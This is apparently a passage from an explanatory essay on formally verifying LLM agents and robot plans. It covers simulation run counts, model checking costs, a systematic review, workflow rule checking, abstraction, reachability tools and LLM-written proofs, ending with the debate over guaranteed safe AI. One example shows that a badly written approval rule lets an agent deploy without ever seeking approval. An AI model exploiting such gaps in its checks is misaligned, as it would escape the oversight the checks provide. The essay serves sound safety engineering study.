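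Parallel queries help much less if the LLM has a memory, because each history then becomes a separate state. On Frozen Lake, 20 moves allow up to 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, histories. One query per history, at one second each, would take 110 years, or 40 days with a thousand queries running at once.

The number of simulation runs needed depends on how rare the failure is, not on how many states the world has. By the 3/n rule, it takes about 3,000 clean runs to show that a failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, and about 3 million to show that it is below 1 in a million. If each run simulates a two-minute delivery in real time, 3,000 runs take 100 hours on one computer and 3 million take more than 11 years. Model checking finds a one-in-a-million violation as easily as a common one because it follows every move, however unlikely, but it works poorly when there are too many states to follow.

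### How the costs multiply

The work in one round of the combined procedure is the sum of the work for translation, model checking and simulation. Repairs, environment conditions and software updates multiply this total.

Suppose a plan needs four rounds of repair. The hospital wants separate evidence for six conditions, day and night with a dry, wet or cluttered floor, and the provider updates the LLM every month. If every check used 3,000 runs, a year's testing would take

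4 × 6 × 12 × 3,000 = 864,000 runs,

or 3.3 years of computer time at two minutes per run.

The real number should be lower, because a round that finds a failure can stop there. If 2% of runs fail, the first failure takes 50 runs on average to find. Only the last round, which finds nothing, has to run in full. But each repair removes a common fault and leaves the rarer ones, so later rounds tend to take longer.

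Repeated rounds of testing also raise the chance of accepting a bad plan. A plan that fails once in 1,000 runs on average has a 5% chance of passing 3,000 runs without a failure. If the LLM produces four such plans in turn, and the engineer accepts the first one that passes, the chance of accepting a bad plan is 1 − 0.95⁴, or 18.5%. To keep that chance below 5% over four rounds, the chance in each round must be no more than about 1.25%, which takes about 4,400 runs per round instead of 3,000.

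The number of possible combinations grows exponentially with the number of conditions. Three conditions with two values each make eight combinations, and ten make 1,024. If a condition can change during a run, the order of its values also matters, so two kinds of lighting over 64 periods give 2⁶⁴ possible sequences.

How much verification an engineer must repeat after an update depends on what was proved. If the engineer replaces the LLM, the exact failure probability of its policy must be recalculated, but a proof that holds for any answer the LLM might give remains valid. The verdict on a plan that the old LLM wrote also remains valid, as long as the robot keeps using that plan. Correcting the world model M can require more rechecking than replacing the LLM. When the engineer adds the slow barrier to M, every plan that relied on the old M must be checked again.

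### What researchers have tested

Dantas and colleagues searched six databases in May 2026 and reviewed 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing the safety of LLM agents. They estimate that existing systems can verify plans of 5 to 30 actions. Work on a large software project can take hundreds of actions, and none of the 38 studies demonstrated model checking on tasks of that length.

The range describes what people have tried more than it describes a measured limit. Dantas and colleagues cite the study by Ramani and colleagues to support it in one place, and Agent-C, AgentSpec and VerifyLLM in another. Agent-C and AgentSpec check the next action, and VerifyLLM checks with an LLM, so none of the three model-checks a whole plan.

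They attribute the limit to the number of states growing exponentially with the length of the plan. That happens only if steps can lead to more than one state. The three-action parcel plan had four states, and a plan of 300 actions in the same unchanging world would have 301. If each action can turn out in two ways and the differences persist, 30 actions allow 2³⁰ outcomes. Dantas and colleagues also estimate that an LLM agent has about 100,000 choices per step, one for each token it can pick. That estimate is too high for an agent with ten tools, because the checker only needs to branch over the tool calls, although free text inside a call can add some of those choices back.

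The review rates its nine main claims with GRADE, a system from medicine for judging how certain a body of evidence is. Seven claims receive the lowest rating, Very Low, which means the true figure probably differs substantially from the reported one. The other two are rated Moderate, but neither is about scale, and the range of 5 to 30 actions has no rating. GRADE's guidelines start observational evidence at Low, but Dantas and colleagues started every claim at High. They advise readers who prefer the stricter standard to lower every rating by one level.

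There is also some doubt about the choice of studies. One person selected them, and when three co-authors repeated the search in September, it returned only 13 of the original 38 studies, along with ten relevant papers the first search had missed. The review is still a useful overview of the field, but its numbers are rough.

One of the Very Low claims, from *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026), is that a program can find structural faults in an agent's workflow in under a second. The paper's tool converts workflows from four common frameworks for building LLM agents into graphs. The nodes are steps, such as an LLM call, a tool call or a person's approval, and the edges show which step can follow which. In one example, a developer adds a step that drafts replies to normal-priority emails but forgets to connect it to the step that sends them. The tool finds this dead end without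 running the agent.

Xavier and colleagues' structural checks took about 105 milliseconds on an artificial graph with 5,000 nodes. They are fast because the tool only has to go through the steps and connections, not every combination of facts. The timing doesn't include rules about the order of events, for which the tool pairs each node with each state of the rule's automaton. A graph of 5,000 nodes and an automaton with three states would give at most 15,000 pairs, so this check would probably be fast too, but the study didn't measure it. The largest check of this kind in the study had 24 pairs. The researchers wrote the 18 test workflows themselves, including the faults, and each workflow had only 5 to 12 nodes.

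An agent that makes up its plan as it goes has no finished graph to check. Even for a fixed workflow, speed is no help if the rule is wrong. One of the 15 rules in the study is meant to ensure that somebody approves each deployment of new software:

deploy → F approve.

This requires approval after the deployment instead of before it. By the tool's definition, an agent breaks the rule only if it deploys again without an approval in between, so an agent that deploys once and never seeks approval would pass.

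### Several agents

Ten copies of the five-state corridor robot have 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, joint states, even before the model includes any people. Dantas and colleagues collect the theoretical results on how this growth affects verification. Some concern computation tree logic (CTL), the branching logic that SENTINEL used. Others concern alternating-time temporal logic (ATL), which can express what a group of agents can force, such as whether two robots can get a parcel to the ward whatever a third robot does. ATL* is a more expressive version of ATL.

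| Problem | Cost |
|---|---|
| CTL, one agent | Polynomial in the size of the model |
| CTL, several agents running together | PSPACE-complete in the size of their separate models |
| ATL, every agent sees everything | Polynomial in the size of the game |
| ATL*, every agent sees everything | 2EXPTIME-complete |
| ATL, agents see only part of the state and remember everything they saw | Undecidable |

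A polynomial amount of time or memory grows like a fixed power of the input size n, such as n². PSPACE-complete problems can be solved with a polynomial amount of memory, but every known method can take exponential time. For 2EXPTIME-complete problems, the time can grow like 2 to the power of 2ⁿ. A problem is undecidable if no algorithm can give the right answer in every case.

The ATL result for agents that see everything is less encouraging than it looks, because the game includes every combination of the agents' states and moves. Ten robots with four possible moves each have over a million joint moves in every state. The last row describes LLM agents better, because they can't see each other's reasoning.

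Although the general problem is undecidable, there are only finitely many strategies to try if the engineer limits the number of steps or how much each agent remembers. Many safety rules can also be checked without ATL. If the corridor rule holds in every joint behaviour of the robots, it holds whatever each robot's goal is. The review's two multi-agent studies use this simpler approach, merging all the agents into a single automaton.

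### What each remedy gives up

Abstraction merges states that differ only in details the rule doesn't need. Dropping 10 of 30 propositions cuts a billion states to about a million. To preserve the guarantee, the smaller model must allow every move that any of the merged states allowed. Then if the smaller model passes, the full model does too, but a counterexample found in the smaller model might not exist in the full one. If the engineer drops the barrier from the corridor model, for instance, people in the model can always step in, and the checker rejects a good plan.

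Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement deals with these false alarms automatically. It tests whether the counterexample is possible in the full model and, if not, restores the detail that rules it out, here the barrier. Dantas and colleagues propose using it to leave an LLM agent's low-risk steps, such as queries that only read data, out of the model. How much this reduces the work of verification would depend on how many details the method has to restore.

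Merging states by averaging their probabilities is less safe than merging their moves. For example, Watson and colleagues built a single perception model from bright and dark images, and it greatly underestimated the danger in the dark.

Bounded search avoids listing the states but guarantees nothing about what happens after its last step. If a robot's battery runs out at step 200, a search up to step 50 finds nothing wrong. This needn't matter for a plan with a fixed number of actions, but there is no natural point to end the search for a robot that makes deliveries until somebody switches it off.

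Statistical model checking runs the model many times at random and counts how often the formula holds. To estimate a probability to within ε with confidence 1 − δ, it is enough to make

n = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

independent runs. For an error of at most 0.01 with 95% confidence, that is about 18,400. The number of states isn't in the formula, so a model with 2³⁰⁰ states needs no more runs than one with four. In exchange, the engineer gets an estimate instead of a proof, and the method is poor at finding rare failures. If a run fails with probability one in a million, there is a 98% chance that 18,400 runs will contain no failure at all.

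The method also needs a probability for every move. Watson and colleagues point out that it doesn't suit models with nondeterminism, in which several moves are possible and nobody has specified how likely each one is. The corridor table is one such model. A program that runs it at random has to choose a probability that somebody steps in late, and the result depends on that choice. An ordinary model checker doesn't need that probability because it tries both possibilities.

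Composition replaces one large check with several small ones. Three components with 1,000 states each can have a billion joint states, but checking them separately covers only 3,000. However, the engineer must find assume-guarantee contracts that the components can meet and that together imply the requirement. If the proof fails, the cause may be poorly chosen contracts rather than a fault in the system. Dantas and colleagues suggest dividing long plans into segments with a contract for each, but doing this for plans that an LLM generates at run time remains an open problem.

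Watson and colleagues divided a run by time. For each period of 20 steps, a matrix A gives the probability of getting from any state to any other without failing, and a list b gives the probability of failing from each state. Over two periods in a row, the failure probabilities are

b₁ + A₁b₂.

The aircraft can fail in the first period, or get through it and fail in the second. Calculating A and b for all the lighting conditions took 79.56 seconds, and combining them into a sequence then takes very little time. PRISM took 481.7 seconds for one sequence of 64 bright periods but 7 seconds for a sequence of two. Dividing the run therefore saves time when runs are long or there are many sequences to compare.

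For a known sequence, this is as accurate as the full model. It loses accuracy when the order is unknown and the engineer has to use the bound for any mixture of conditions. That bound assumes every period is the worst kind, so a day with 99 bright periods and one dark one gets the same bound as a day with 100 dark ones.

Reachability tools handle continuous motion, where a program cannot list every position because there are infinitely many. They start from the region where a car might be and calculate, for each later moment, a region that contains everywhere it could be. If none of these regions touches an unsafe one, every run from those starting positions is safe. *Verse* (Li, Braught and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that does this for several cars or drones at once. Each vehicle has modes, such as cruising, braking and stopped, and the tool considers only the combinations of modes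 that can occur. It verified a scenario with seven cars in 90 seconds on a laptop.

In another test, a line of cars brakes one after another, and no car may come within 1 metre of the one ahead. The true smallest gap is between 11.5 and 12.9 metres. The table compares Verse with JuliaReach, a tool that tracks the regions more precisely.

| Cars | Mode combinations Verse visited | Verse, time | Verse, proven gap | JuliaReach, time | JuliaReach, proven gap |
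|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 of 9 | 1.8 s | 11.13 m | 77.5 s | 11.88 m |
| 3 | 7 of 27 | 6.2 s | 7.70 m | 242.6 s | 11.90 m |
| 4 | 11 of 81 | 21.5 s | 4.26 m | 446.8 s | 11.97 m |

Verse is much faster than JuliaReach, but the gap it can prove shrinks by about 3.4 metres with each extra car. If this continued, the proven gap for five cars would be about 0.8 metres, and Verse could no longer confirm the rule even though the cars would be far apart. The proven gap shrinks because Verse represents each region as a box, which records the ranges of possible positions and speeds but not which position goes with which speed. Each car therefore adds its own uncertainty to that of the car in front. Verse's running time also more than triples with each extra car, and its speed advantage over JuliaReach falls from 42 times to 21.

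Frequent decisions can loosen the result in the same way. The researchers tested a controller that acts 100 times a second. Including the controller in the motion calculation gave a region 1.21 times its original size after one second. Modelling each decision as a separate step gave a region 105 times its original size, and the calculation took 16 times as long. An engineer who models every decision in a control loop separately may therefore get a result too loose to use.

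Verse can allow for a fixed range of sensor error, such as up to half a metre in any direction. But Li and colleagues acknowledge that its sensor model doesn't fully capture the errors of learned perception, which vary with the situation, or the effects of lighting and weather. The fixed range can cover a camera that places the nurse slightly too far to the left, but not one that misses the nurse altogether.

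### Cheaper proofs and the accuracy of the world model

The cost of proof was long the main obstacle to verifying software. The proofs for CompCert, a verified compiler for the programming language C, take eight times as many lines as the compiler, according to Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025). Kleppmann (2025) argued in *Prediction* that AI would make proofs vastly cheaper, because it doesn't matter if an LLM writes nonsense. A small, trusted program rejects any invalid proof, and the LLM tries again.

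*Can we secure AI with formal methods* (2025) reports success rates of 27% in the proof language Lean, 44% in Verus, which verifies Rust programs, and 82% in Dafny for general-purpose LLMs writing code together with a proof that it is correct. Progress has been fast, as the success rate in Dafny on verification alone rose from 68% to 96% within a year.

Such proofs also have limits. If an LLM proves that a single-threaded program can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size, the proof doesn't cover larger inputs or multithreaded versions. But proofs are becoming much easier to produce, so the combined procedure could use an LLM to write them for the program that filters the robot's commands, or for the contracts between the robot's components.

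Proofs about software work so well partly because the world model is unusually good. Engineers design chips to follow a written description of what each instruction does, so a proof based on that description nearly always applies to the chip. They have no comparable description of how nurses and porters behave or how slippery a wet floor will be.

Researchers disagree about how far guarantees can extend into that world. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose equipping AI systems with a world model, a safety specification, and a verifier that produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. This is the check M ⊗ C ⊨ Φ on a much larger scale, and the guarantee can limit the probability of harm rather than rule it out. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency set up its Safeguarded AI programme, directed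 by Dalrymple, to develop the approach.

Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that a proof is about symbols, and applies to the world only as far as those symbols describe it accurately. For the most serious threats from AI, which involve people, biology and whole societies, Dickson doubts that anyone can build an accurate enough model or measure the starting conditions well enough to use it. Better AI wouldn't necessarily help, because the missing information has to come from the world.

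Supporters can reply that a guarantee doesn't require an exact prediction. The theorem by Yang and colleagues shows that M only has to contain everything that can really happen, and it may contain much more. The engineer doesn't need to know how long the barrier takes to close if the model allows any closing time and the robot waits for a sensor to confirm that the barrier is down. Engineers can also change the world to fit the model. A barrier, for example, removes the need to predict when a porter will step into the corridor, which nobody can do.

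This reply is convincing for the barrier but less so for the camera. If M allows the camera to report "clear" whenever somebody is in the corridor, no plan that relies on the camera can pass. To get a useful result, the engineer has to make an assumption about how often or in which situations the camera fails, and support it with data. The same problem is far worse for an AI system that can write to anyone or order materials from a laboratory. If the model includes everything people might do in response, almost no action can pass, but a narrower model might omit the response that causes the harm.

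Dickson therefore seems right about open-ended threats, at least for now, while the approach of Dalrymple and colleagues is promising where people can build or enclose the environment. Proofs that take less effort make that approach easier to use there, but don't extend it to other environments. For example, an LLM could quickly produce a valid proof that the corridor plan is safe in the original model, where the barrier closes at once. The proof would pass the checker even though the real barrier takes four seconds to come down.
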